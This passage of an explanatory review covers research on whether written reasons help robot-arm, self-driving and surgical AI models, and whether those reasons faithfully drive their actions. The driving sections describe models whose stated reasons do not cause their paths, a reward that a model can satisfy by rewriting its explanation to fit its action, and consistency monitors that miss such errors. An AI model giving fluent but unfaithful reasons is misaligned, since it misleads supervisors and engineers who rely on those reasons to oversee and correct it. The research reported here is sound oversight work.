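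Without any text, the model succeeded in 19.0 per cent of trials. Describing the next movement raised the success rate by 4.1 percentage points, and predicting the gripper's path across the image raised it by 4.8. Stating only the goal lowered it by 1.2 points, and stating only the plan lowered it by 0.8. Using all the kinds of text together raised it by 8.2. The goal and the plan would tell a person most about the robot's intentions, but neither was of much use to the robot by itself.

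Inaccurate text hurt performance more. In simulation, the simulator provided nearly exact object positions. For recordings of real robots, the researchers relied on a detector, whose boxes often jumped between nearly identical frames. When the model first trained on such recordings, learning to write the boxes lowered its success by 6.1 points, and learning to write the gripper's position lowered it by 5.6. The researchers call this "CoT contamination". Randomly leaving the text out of half the training examples reduced these losses to 1.0 and 0.8 points.

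Random omission did not solve the problem at a larger scale. As the researchers added recordings from three more collections, success on VLABench's familiar tasks fell to 3.6 points below that of a model with no such pre-training. They blame the design, in which the model writes a long text and continues directly into the action, so errors in the text can carry over into the movement. The added recordings also came from different robots and settings, so errors in the text may not be the only cause.

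### ERVLA learns from text but acts without it

The same researchers then built ERVLA, in which a language model processes the images and the instruction, and a second network turns the language model's internal state into smooth movements. During training, the language model wrote the text for a random half of the examples and proposed five candidate movements for each situation. After training, ERVLA normally moves the robot without writing anything.

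ERVLA succeeded in 86.9 per cent of trials on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes features such as the camera, lighting and layout. Without text in its training, it succeeded in 70.8 per cent. A version that learned from text but did not propose candidate movements succeeded in 61.9 per cent. The text seems to have helped when something else in the training tied the network's internal state closely to movement.

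ERVLA's lead over the best existing models was much smaller. π0.5, a general-purpose VLA, scored 85.5 per cent on LIBERO-Plus. On real robots, ERVLA averaged 55 per cent and π0.5 averaged 53. The gap was wider when people described an object indirectly, for example as the one that was not a fruit. ERVLA then scored 42 per cent and π0.5 scored 31, a difference of about three trials out of the 25 at each level of difficulty.

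ERVLA's benchmark scores come from runs without text, so they don't measure what writing would have added. They do support Chen and colleagues' finding that a robot can learn from written reasons and keep much of the benefit after it stops writing them. The two studies' results differ more on writing during use. ECoT was the best method on Chen and colleagues' real arm but the worst of five in the Xiaomi tests, at 24 per cent. The models and training data differed, so these results don't settle whether writing during use helps. Text is more likely to be worth writing when it is accurate and the robot has time.

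### What a silent robot can explain

If a robot trained on written reasons keeps its skill when it no longer writes out its plans, it can adapt well without explaining its decisions. The reasons in its training improve how it acts, but the finished network is as opaque as any other. A hospital robot trained this way might handle the flooded corridor better and still give the porter no reason for stopping. The porter also couldn't correct it by editing its text.

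Learning to explain made these robots better at unfamiliar tasks, which doesn't fit the usual trade-off between interpretability and adaptability. They were slower only when they had to explain while working, but that gives a manufacturer that wants a fast robot a reason to switch the explanations off.

Engineers can turn the text back on in a model trained with reasoning dropout, but the model may then behave differently, which makes accidents harder to investigate. If an arm hits an obstacle while running with the text off, an engineer might repeat the task with the text on and see the arm avoid the obstacle. The text would not explain the collision because it would describe the successful attempt.

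Alternatively, a second copy of the model could write text while the first one acts. This would be a post-hoc explanation, so editing it would not change the movement. It might work better for the robot to act without writing anything until someone interrupts it, then write out its plan and wait for a correction. The delay would matter less because the arm would already have stopped.

### When the scene changes halfway through

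The tests so far changed the camera, the objects or the instructions before the robot started. They measure generalisation, but a working robot must also cope when someone moves the cup it is reaching for. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models on this in simulation.

Each of the 8,000 test cases consists of two runs with the same starting position and instruction. In the first run, nothing unexpected happens. The second run repeats the first one's actions exactly until the gripper approaches the object. The simulator then makes one change, such as moving the target, shifting the camera or adding an obstacle, and the model must continue from there. Because the two runs are identical until the change, the difference in success between them measures the change's effect.

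All 14 models did worse after the change, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. π0.5's success rate fell from 79.7 to 65.7 per cent. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, had the smallest drop, but only because it had succeeded in 26 per cent of the undisturbed runs. After the change, it failed in more than half of the cases it had previously solved. Moving the target was the most damaging change for 11 of the models. It lowered π0.5's success rate by 34.6 points, whereas a change in lighting barely affected that model.

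One likely cause is that these models plan several actions at once and finish some of them before they process a new image. Zhang and colleagues varied how often four models received a new image, but at every setting success was still at least 11 percentage points lower after a change. X-VLA succeeded in 39 per cent of the changed runs when it received a new image every 16 actions, but in only 11 per cent when it received one every two. Removing the text to make decisions faster is therefore unlikely to be enough, although these intervals count actions and so don't measure the delay that writing causes.

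Some of the failures had little to do with timing. X-VLA succeeded in 68 per cent of runs with the original camera view, in 12 per cent when the view shifted partway through, and in only 1 per cent when it had the new view from the start. It almost always failed with the new view, and the progress it made before the shift helped.

These drops may be somewhat overstated. Automated checks confirmed that the altered scenes were physically valid, but Zhang and colleagues had not finished the human checks that every task was still possible. The 14 models also differ in size, training and design, so their scores can't show whether written reasoning helps a robot cope with a sudden change. Running one model through the same pairs with and without written reasoning would test this.

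Writing out a plan could help by making the model locate the cup again after it moves. But reusing text could make the arm slower to respond. After a person corrects the text, ECoT keeps the edited version for five steps, and if the cup moves during those steps, the text will still give the cup's old position.

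## Driving models that state their reasons

A car in traffic can't pause to write out a plan, as a robot arm can. In October 2025 the chip maker NVIDIA presented Alpamayo-R1 (since renamed Alpamayo 1), a VLA that writes a short reason for its next manoeuvre and then plans the car's path, all within a tenth of a second. To test whether the written reason affects the path, other researchers have replaced the text before the model plans. In the newer Alpamayo 1.5, the meaning of the text affects the path, though much less than the camera images do. In some other driving models, the meaning hardly affects it.

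### Reasons written after the drive

NVIDIA's recordings of human driving, like the robot-arm demonstrations used for embodied chain-of-thought, did not include reasons for the actions they showed. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticises earlier collections of driving explanations for giving vague advice, such as "be cautious", and for citing events that the driver could not yet have seen. The second fault arose because the people or models writing the explanations had watched the whole video.

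In NVIDIA's labelling method, Chain of Causation, labellers note possible causes before they see what the driver did. They start at a moment about half a second before the car changes its behaviour, for example by braking. They first watch only the two seconds before that moment and note what might matter, such as a red light or a pedestrian. Then they watch the next six seconds and choose the driver's decision from a fixed list, with seven options for speed and eight for steering. Finally, they write a sentence linking the decision to the causes they noted.

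The dataset has 700,000 video segments. Language models such as GPT-5 labelled most of them by the same steps, but NVIDIA considers it essential that about a tenth of the data have human-checked labels. GPT-5 also graded the results, and its grades agreed with people's 92 per cent of the time. By those grades, the new texts linked cause and decision more than twice as well as free-form explanations did. The labels are still guesses about the driver's motives. For example, if a driver slowed because a passenger felt ill, the label would attribute the slowing to something on the road.

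### From a sentence to a path

Alpamayo-R1's language model processes the camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes about 40 tokens of text. A second network plans the path. It starts with random values for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path at 64 moments over the next 6.4 seconds, and improves them in small steps:

new a = a + δ × v(a, o, Reason)

Here a is the list of accelerations and curvatures, o is the images and recent motion, Reason is the text, and v is the direction of change the network calculates. With δ = 0.2, the network takes five steps. If one acceleration starts at 1 and v is −3 at every step, the acceleration ends at 1 − 5 × 0.2 × 3 = −2, so the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared.

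Since v depends on both o and Reason, the second network can respond to a pedestrian in the images whether or not the text mentions one. Alpamayo-R1's design therefore allows the text to influence the path but doesn't guarantee that it will. CW-Net's scoring layer, by contrast, could not bypass its named concepts.

### Rewarding agreement between text and path

After this first stage of training, NVIDIA found that the text and the path often disagreed. At one stop sign, the instruction in the text was to stop and then accelerate, but the planned path stopped halfway and never continued. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reduce such mismatches. The model produces several texts and paths for the same scene, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

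The score has three parts. A large language model grades the text from 0 to 5 against the reference text. For the second part, a set of rules translates the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate", and awards 1 if both speed and steering match the text and 0 otherwise. The third part rewards smooth paths that stay close to the human driver's and avoid collisions. NVIDIA tested these rewards on a small version with half a billion parameters.

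| Training | Text grade | Agreement of text and path | Distance from driver's path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for text | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reward for text and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reward for text, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the text improved the explanations but made them match the driving less often. Adding a reward for agreement between the text and the driving corrected this and also brought the path closer to the human driver's. However, the model can earn that reward by changing the path to fit the text or the reverse. If it changes the text to fit the path, the text would describe the path accurately without causing it.

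### Gains in rare situations and 70 milliseconds of delay

NVIDIA, which developed Alpamayo-R1, compared it with a version trained on the same clips to output only a path. It reported that in difficult scenes, the best of Alpamayo-R1's six proposed paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's, against 0.99 metres for the path-only version, an improvement of about 12 per cent. In more ordinary scenes the improvement was about 5 per cent. Written reasons thus helped more in rare situations, as they had on the real robot arm. But a car has to follow one path, and scoring the best of six credits the model with a good path it might not have chosen.

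NVIDIA also had both versions drive through 75 difficult 20-second scenes in a simulator built from recorded journeys. The version with text left the road in 11 per cent of scenes, and the version without text in 17 per cent. With text, close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent. NVIDIA describes this as a 25 per cent reduction, but the difference is less than one scene in 75, and the margins of error were 2 to 3 percentage points. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. When NVIDIA counted only encounters the car was responsible for, the two versions were almost equal, at 0.87 and 0.86. The other road users repeated their recorded movements, so they could not brake or swerve in response to the car.

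Writing the text increased planning time from 29 to 99 milliseconds per plan on a powerful workstation graphics card. A car travels about 1 metre at 50 kilometres an hour, or 2.1 metres at 110, in those extra 70 milliseconds. NVIDIA gives 100 milliseconds as the usual limit for driving, so a text twice as long would exceed it. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) proposes ways to speed up the model and identifies path generation as the remaining bottleneck after changes to the reasoning stage.

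NVIDIA suggests that a future model could write reasons only in dangerous or ambiguous scenes. That would save time on an empty road, but the model would first have to recognise such scenes, and it might miss an unfamiliar hazard.

The released Alpamayo-R1 was trained only by imitation. NVIDIA added reinforcement learning in Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter model released in 2026. Manalu and colleagues, whose tests come later in this section, write that the two models differ only in this added training, but Uber's researchers write that version 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. If Uber's researchers are right, any difference in the models' performance can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

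### Replacing the text while the car drives

Researchers have tested whether such reasons are faithful by changing the text while keeping the images the same. They have also edited the images to remove the object mentioned in the text, to see whether the text and the path both change.

Researchers at Uber (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the first method in *VLADriveBench* to test three driving VLAs, Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION, in the CARLA driving simulator. They first measured how often each model's text agreed with its driving. ORION did best, with agreement between 74 and 100 per cent in every type of scene. Agreement for Alpamayo 1.5 fell to 13 per cent when it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car, partly because it had slowed down early and kept writing that it should slow when it was already crawling.

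The researchers then replaced the text. On an empty road, they gave Alpamayo 1.5 a text about a car ahead, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20.1 metres less than with its own text. A text about a pedestrian shortened the distance by 14.9 metres. To check that the replacement procedure was not the cause, they also put each model's own text back through it, and the planned path didn't change.

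ORION also responded to its text, but not to the text's meaning. Text that had accompanied braking shortened the planned distance in 81.9 per cent of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it in 81.4 per cent of steps, by 0.43 metres. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's text matched its driving because both depended on the same images. Choosing between the models by how well their text matched their driving would therefore have favoured ORION, even though its text explained less.

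### When a faithful reason is wrong

Alpamayo 1.5's text could help or harm its driving. On one suburban route, the model repeatedly got stuck while writing about speed bumps and animals that didn't exist, and it didn't finish in any of four runs. When the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. Similarly, the robot arm recovered after a person corrected its text.

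The same instruction was dangerous when there was a real obstacle. Given a text stating that the road was clear, Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. It always stopped for a car that filled the lane, whatever the text. When it used its own text, it stopped for all of these obstacles.

Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. If the text affects the driving, errors in the text can too. The meaning of ORION's text had little effect on its driving, which protected it from errors in the text but also meant the text could not explain the driving. Vulnerability to such errors is a different drawback of interpretability from having fewer policies to choose from. An engineer might reduce it by limiting what the text can do, for example by letting it slow the car but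 never override braking for a visible obstacle. The text would then no longer explain every stop, and the display would need to show when the limit had taken effect.

The danger on real roads is probably lower than these collisions suggest. Unlike ORION, which was trained in CARLA, the Alpamayo models were trained on real video, and CARLA's unfamiliar images may have made Alpamayo 1.5 rely more on its text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the model's effect sizes as upper limits.

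### The same test on real roads

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested the Alpamayo models on 349 events from recordings of real driving, in the format those models normally receive. They also tested a fourth model, AutoVLA. The researchers deleted the reasoning text, reversed its decision or replaced the decision with one from another scene. A reversal might change "nudge left" to "nudge right" and change which side the text says a truck is on.

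A network may react to any change of wording, so the researchers also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average change in the path, in metres. The ORION figures come from a different set of recordings.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision reversed | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
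|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected ORION and AutoVLA more than changing its meaning did. In Alpamayo 1.5, however, deleting the text moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, while a false text moved it by up to 0.64 metres. This may be because a correct reason mostly repeats what the path network already gets from the images, so the car hardly needs it, but a wrong one can still send the car off course.

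Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove objects that the models had named, such as a stopped truck. They removed 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. The new texts never mentioned the missing object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. But the path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its text from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed almost the same. The researchers give examples of such cases but don't count them.

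They did count how often the unedited text gave the correct direction. Alpamayo 1.5 ended up on the side it had named in 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as chance would predict. Alpamayo-R1 did so in 59 of 121. AutoVLA did so in 66 of 74, but reversing its decisions moved its path much less than it did for Alpamayo 1.5. As with ORION, good agreement did not mean that the text determined the path.

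The direction test may overstate how often the Alpamayo models' text contradicts their driving, because it compares the text with the side on which the path ends, up to 6.4 seconds later. A car that nudges right around a truck on a road that bends left may still end up on the left. This could explain some of the 84 contradictions and part of the gap between this result and the agreement of 0.83 to 0.85 that NVIDIA reported for its small model. NVIDIA's rules compared manoeuvres rather than endpoints.

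### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

Nguyen et al. and Manalu et al. both found that the meaning of a model's text affects its driving more consistently in Alpamayo 1.5 than in Alpamayo-R1, and hardly at all in ORION. Their descriptions of Alpamayo 1.5 differ more than their measurements do. Nguyen et al. call its text "strongly causal", whereas Manalu et al. find it "weakly coupled" to the driving.

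Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared the effect with different things. Reversing a decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 19 per cent as much as blanking its cameras did. Blanking the cameras is such an extreme change that it makes this effect look small. The same reversal moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane.

The Uber researchers also replaced the text at every step of a continuing drive, so small changes accumulated. In a single plan, a false pedestrian shortened the next two seconds of travel by only 0.35 metres. Manalu and colleagues changed one plan at a time, without letting the car drive on afterwards. Their scenes also contained real traffic, so the images were more likely to conflict with the text than images of an empty simulated road were.

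The second study is the better guide to how much the text normally matters on real roads, because it used the kind of video Alpamayo was trained on. The first study is more informative about what happens when a wrong text persists for several seconds.

### Training for consistent reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), from Stanford University, NVIDIA and other institutions, asked whether training could make stated reasons more faithful. They first had an annotator compare the reasons Alpamayo gave in 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. Its driving paths often improved even where the reasons had stayed the same or become worse, so better driving was not a reliable sign of better reasons.

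They then trained their own driving model to write a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before planning the path. A second model, Pinocchio, checks five links in this chain, such as whether the description fits the image and whether the path carries out the decision. For each link it estimates a probability c that the two parts are consistent. The driving model's reward, apart from a part for correct formatting, is

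−(distance from the driver's path) + sum of ln c over the five links

The model receives a penalty of 0.11 for a link that Pinocchio scores at 0.9 and 2.3 for one scored at 0.1. A single clear contradiction therefore adds a larger penalty than five slightly doubtful links combined.

This model was trained on American roads, and 61 per cent of its outputs on German roads passed all five checks. For a version with the same starting point but rewarded only for accurate paths, the figure was 43 per cent. The consistent model's paths were about 4 per cent further from the human driver's than that version's were. Gemini judged these results and had also labelled the examples from which Pinocchio learned, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases.

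The model's advantage appeared in unusual scenes. The researchers used Gemini to edit hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 German scenes. The new model recognised the hazard in its text and planned a suitable response because of it in 7.6 per cent of these scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes rather than three. The version rewarded only for accurate paths also succeeded in three.

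Judged on the path alone, the new model responded to the hazard in 32 per cent of scenes, compared with 24 per cent for the version rewarded for accurate paths and 15 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. This is modest evidence that training for consistent reasons helps a car generalise, while making its ordinary driving slightly worse. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because Pinocchio checks whether the parts of the chain are consistent with each other but doesn't change one part to see whether the next changes too. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass every check while calculating its path in some other way.

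### Checking the text against the path on the road

A car could run a similar check while driving. A monitor would classify both the text and the path as decisions, such as "yield", and raise an alarm if the two differed. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) develops such monitors for Alpamayo 1.5 and collects 150 pairs of texts and paths to test them. Its annotators judged whether each text was reliable without using the path, which distinguishes texts that describe the road wrongly from paths that don't follow the text.

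This separation matters because a text can be wrong and still match the path. On the suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about an obstacle that wasn't there and stopped, so a check for consistency alone would have missed the error. The 150 pairs also contain no examples of crossing a lane line to avoid an obstacle, pulling over or abandoning a manoeuvre, because Alpamayo rarely or never writes texts about these. A car may need these manoeuvres in an unplanned situation, and the pairs can't show whether a monitor would work then.

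False alarms could be a problem too. A monitor that stopped the car whenever the path ended on the opposite side from the one stated in the text would have interrupted 84 of the 155 drives that Manalu and colleagues examined. Designers would need a finer measure of steering before they could safely let such a monitor activate the backup controller.

Many texts are also too general to check. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAY THE SAME, ACT DIFFERENTLY*, gave a language model only the text from 1,181 Alpamayo clips and asked it to predict whether the car would stop. It was right 84 per cent of the time, but always predicting "no" would have been right 76 per cent of the time. In 37 per cent of clips, the text was identical to that of a clip with the opposite outcome. The most common sentence, about keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared in 245 clips whose planned paths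 ranged from 10 to 208 metres long. Feng and colleagues also showed that deliberately altered images can make a path unsafe without changing the text.

### What a fluent but unfaithful reason does to a supervisor

Suppose a car slows beside a crossing because of a shadow on the road, but displays "slow down for the pedestrian" to its remote supervisor. The supervisor now has a reason to expect the car to slow for the next pedestrian, and may let it approach a busy crossing at full speed. The safety driver in the CW-Net cyclist test drew a similar conclusion from watching the car stop, but a written reason makes the mistake easier because it seems to confirm what the supervisor already believes. Without the text, the supervisor might have wondered why the car slowed. How often people overtrust the car in this way depends on how they use explanations as well as on whether the explanations are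 faithful.

The supervisor's corrections could also fail. If the car's model treats text as ORION does, typing "pedestrian ahead" may have no more effect than typing meaningless words. The engineers who review the drive afterwards have the same text in their records. If they believe it, they may conclude that the car handles pedestrians well and look for faults elsewhere. The car would then continue to brake for shadows and might not brake for people.

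## A surgical robot directed by plain-language instructions

SRT-H, a surgical robot system from Johns Hopkins and Stanford universities, uses words as commands, whereas a driving model's written reason may have no effect on the path the car takes. One network watches the operation and writes a short instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube", and a second network turns it into movement. A surgeon can read the instructions and replace one that is wrong.

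Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *SRT-H* that the system completed one stage of gallbladder removal without human intervention on all eight pig organs they tested. Most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*.

### Seventeen steps on two tubes

Two tubes connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. The surgeon places three clips on the duct and cuts it, then clips and cuts the artery in a similar way (Krywko, 2025, *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot*). SRT-H attempted only this stage. Axel Krieger, the study's senior author, explained on Science Friday that another large part of the operation is separating the gallbladder from the liver.

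The researchers divided the stage into 17 steps, so even a low failure rate per step adds up. A robot that succeeded at each step 99 per cent of the time would complete all 17 in about 84 per cent of operations. At 95 per cent per step, that falls to about 42 per cent. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) gives this as a reason to train the robot to recover from small mistakes, since nobody can prevent all of them.

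### From video to words to movement

SRT-H controls a da Vinci, a robot that surgeons normally steer by hand from a console. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a DeepLearning.AI article, explains that every three seconds, the upper of SRT-H's two networks processes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body. The network then outputs an instruction for the current step, a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs a correction, and a corrective instruction such as "move right arm to the right".

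The lower network receives the step instruction if the flag is "no" and the correction if the flag is "yes". It combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates about two seconds of movement.

Suppose the robot tries to grab the gallbladder but closes its gripper on nothing. The upper network sets the flag to "yes" and writes "move the left gripper closer to me". Once the gripper is in a better position, the flag returns to "no" and the lower network again receives "grab gallbladder".

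### How corrections become training data

Both networks learned by imitating people. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, the training data consisted of about 17 hours of recordings from 34 pig tissues, which annotators divided into roughly 16,000 short labelled sequences. The project page puts the number of demonstrations at about 18,000. Krywko reports that a trained research assistant, rather than a surgeon, operated the robot during the demonstrations.

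A network that copies only successful demonstrations never learns what to do after a missed grasp. The researchers therefore deliberately caused failures, for example by misaligning the robot's grippers, and then demonstrated how to recover. They stored these recordings separately and set the correction flag to "yes" for each. Annotators also wrote a corrective instruction wherever an operator had changed course partway through a movement.

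The upper network was then trained further on corrections people made while the robot was running. Krieger told Medical Design Briefs, a trade magazine, that the robot would announce its next action and the surgeon could answer, for example, "No, clip the duct first." The answer redirected the robot and became a training example. He said that by the final tests, the robot no longer needed such corrections.

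Hospitals could use the same method to update the robot after deployment, because a spoken correction includes the label that an annotator would otherwise have to write. But the correction would change how the robot handles later patients only after retraining, which would be subject to the rules on changing medical devices.

### Eight successes and their limits

SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each of the eight gallbladders, none of which it had trained on. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself six times per procedure on average. In the project's videos, the clip applier overshoots its target in one case and reaches for both tubes at once in another. The upper network corrects it each time. People still loaded new clips and changed the robot's tools, as a surgical nurse usually does.

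Eight operations are too few to establish a low failure rate. A robot that failed in one operation out of four would still complete eight in a row about 10 per cent of the time.

According to DeepLearning.AI's article, the upper network predicted the next step with 97 per cent accuracy and the correction flag with 95 per cent, but chose the right correction from 18 kinds of movement only 70 per cent of the time. It makes 100 decisions in five minutes, so if those rates held during an operation, about five flags would be wrong in that time. A wrong correction need not ruin the operation, because the network reassesses the scene every three seconds, but it is more serious if the robot is about to cut.

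In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H made smoother movements and moved the instruments less, but was nearly 41 per cent slower. The researchers modified the robot's instruments to make the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore can't show whose clips would have held better.

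### Would it work without the words?

Kim and colleagues also tested versions of SRT-H without the corrective instructions, without the further training from people's corrections, and with a single network in place of the two levels. They concluded that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering from mistakes. This suggests that an intermediate stage with readable output can help a robot recover even when no one reads that output.

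However, the single-network version removed both the words and the division of the task between two networks. Dividing a long operation into steps might help just as much if the upper network sent an unlabelled code, like the list of numbers in the walking robot that used RMA. To find out what the words contribute, researchers would have to keep both networks and replace only the instructions with such a code. If the two versions performed equally well, the worded instructions would give the surgeon something to read without making the robot perform worse.

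### What an instruction leaves out

An instruction shows the surgeon which step comes next, and a correction shows which way the robot is about to move, but neither gives the reason. "Place second clip on left tube" doesn't explain why the network judged the first clip secure, or what in the image made it identify that tube as the correct one. "Move right arm to the right" could mean that the clip is too close to the other tube or that the arm is blocking the view. A surgeon who has noticed one of these problems can't tell whether the robot is responding to the same one.

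The instructions also don't show how the lower network calculates the movement. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tested SRT-H's policy in a learned simulator, a neural network that generates video of the predicted results of the robot's movements. One of the tasks was to cut the cystic duct, and the failures included scissors that missed the duct and a robot that grabbed and cut the wrong tube. In a real operation, a surgeon could hear a correct instruction, agree with it and still see the robot cut in the wrong place.

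Because an instruction to SRT-H is one of the lower network's inputs, it can be a faithful explanation of the movement in a way that a description written afterwards can't. But that network also receives images, and these alone might determine the next step. The Robot Report notes that SRT-H responds to spoken commands such as "grab the gallbladder head", which is evidence that instructions affect its movements in at least some situations. A stricter test would keep the images fixed and change only the instruction, as researchers have done with driving models.

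In a related suturing experiment, *SutureBot* (2025), a person replaced the upper network and gave the instructions by hand, and the robot did about as well as before. The upper network may have been choosing steps as well as a person would, or the instructions may have barely affected the lower network, so the result is less informative than it seems. Either way, better instructions would not have helped much with the harder problem, the movement itself. One of the policies tested completed only three of ten sutures from start to finish.

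Another design puts part of the robot's reasons in writing. *SurgeCount* (2026) presents a two-armed robot that counts surgical sponges, a check staff do to ensure none is left inside a patient. An operator writes a protocol that states which steps may follow which, and what must be visible before each step counts as done. A vision-language model chooses the next step under that protocol only after the current one ends, and the system logs every choice. If the robot moves something aside before grasping a sponge, the reason, according to the protocol, is that the sponge's thread was hidden. The judgement that the thread was hidden still comes from an opaque network.

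### STAR asks before it stitches

Krieger's group had earlier built the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which showed the surgeon a plan as an explanation. In *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2021) used STAR to stitch two cut ends of intestine together.

STAR waits for a pause in the patient's breathing, when the tissue is still. It then scans the tissue, finds glowing markers the surgical team placed at the corners, and calculates two plans. One spaces the stitches evenly, 3 millimetres apart, and the other adds stitches at the corners, where leaks are more likely. The surgeon chooses and approves one.

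After each stitch, STAR takes a new image and recommends a new plan if any marker has moved more than 3 millimetres. The surgeon must also approve this plan. A shift that large is more than half the width of the tool's jaw, so the next stitch would probably miss. If the markers have moved only 2 millimetres, STAR suggests keeping the old plan.

STAR adapted by replanning, with a person's permission each time, and the condition for replanning is a single number that anyone can check. The Robot Report understates this adaptability when it describes STAR as following a rigid, predetermined plan.

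Saeidi and colleagues compared STAR with surgeons on artificial intestine that moved as if a patient were breathing. Four surgeons each used both hand-held instruments and a da Vinci, and two started with each method. STAR stitched five samples, and the surgeons stitched four with each method.

| | STAR | Hand-held instruments | Surgeon steering a da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 55.4 | 51.1 | 32.0 |
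| Needle corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Variation in stitch spacing | 26% | 45% | 41% |

STAR made the most consistent stitches but took 23 minutes longer than surgeons using a da Vinci robot. Replanning and supervision accounted for almost 20 of those minutes.

When the robot operated on four live pigs, the researchers required more approvals, including one before it fired the needle. The operation took 62 minutes on average, compared with 26 for a surgeon operating by hand on a single control animal. Planning took 8.5 minutes and supervision 10.2, together about half of the difference. Most of the rest came from the low speed limits the researchers had set for safety.

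### Approving a plan or correcting a movement

SRT-H had no such delays in its tests because nobody had to approve anything. With a surgeon supervising and speaking up only when something was wrong, most steps could still run without a pause, but the surgeon would have little time to prevent a mistake. If the surgeon needs four seconds to hear an instruction, judge it and answer, the robot may already have completed the two seconds of movement that followed it.

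The delay would do little harm in most steps, since the robot can repeat a missed grasp, but it can't undo a cut. A sensible compromise would be to let the robot continue through the reversible steps and wait for approval before each of its two cuts. At five seconds per approval, this would add ten seconds to the operation. The robot already stops while an assistant swaps the clip applier for the cutter, so the surgeon could often check the next instruction then.

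A surgeon who approves an instruction still knows less about what the robot will do than one who approves a plan. STAR's surgeon could see where each stitch would go, but "cut the duct" doesn't specify where along the duct to cut. SRT-H could not easily show the exact spot in advance, because its lower network plans only about two seconds ahead.

### From dead tissue to live animals

SRT-H was tested on gallbladders from dead pigs, which did not bleed or move with breathing. The robot still performed well when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, which was not in its training data. This was a useful test of whether it could handle a new appearance, but dye doesn't keep flowing and hiding the tube the robot is about to clip, as blood can. The test covered one stage of one operation on eight organs, which is too little to support Krieger's claim to The Robot Report that the system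 was like a robot learning to drive on "any road, in any condition".

STAR placed 83 per cent of its stitches correctly at the first attempt in artificial intestine, but only 66 per cent in live pigs. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to swollen tissue, variation in the animals' size and instruments that bent under pressure. Breathing and nearby large blood vessels will probably delay autonomous surgery in the chest even further, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*.

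Training a robot for live operations also requires recordings of how surgeons move their instruments. Kim told Krywko that the da Vinci's manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, would not release its data, and suggested attaching sensors to hand-held instruments instead. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in Seoul did this for removing the appendix in rabbits. Their policy, trained on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits, completed the operation in three of four other rabbits. They write that training the policy on dead tissue first "did not change a single in-vivo decision".

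Their policy receives only the last 0.2 seconds of the operation, which is too little to determine how far the procedure has progressed. A second network is supposed to identify the current phase from the video: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting. It failed with the endoscope used in the live tests, so the surgeon selected each phase by pressing a key.

The part that failed does the same job as SRT-H's upper network, which is a reason to doubt that SRT-H's instructions would stay accurate in a living patient. Named steps also let the surgeon step in. The motion policy expected one of four phases that a person could recognise, so the surgeon could choose the phase and leave the movements to the robot. If the two networks had communicated through an unlabelled code, the surgeon would not have known what to enter.

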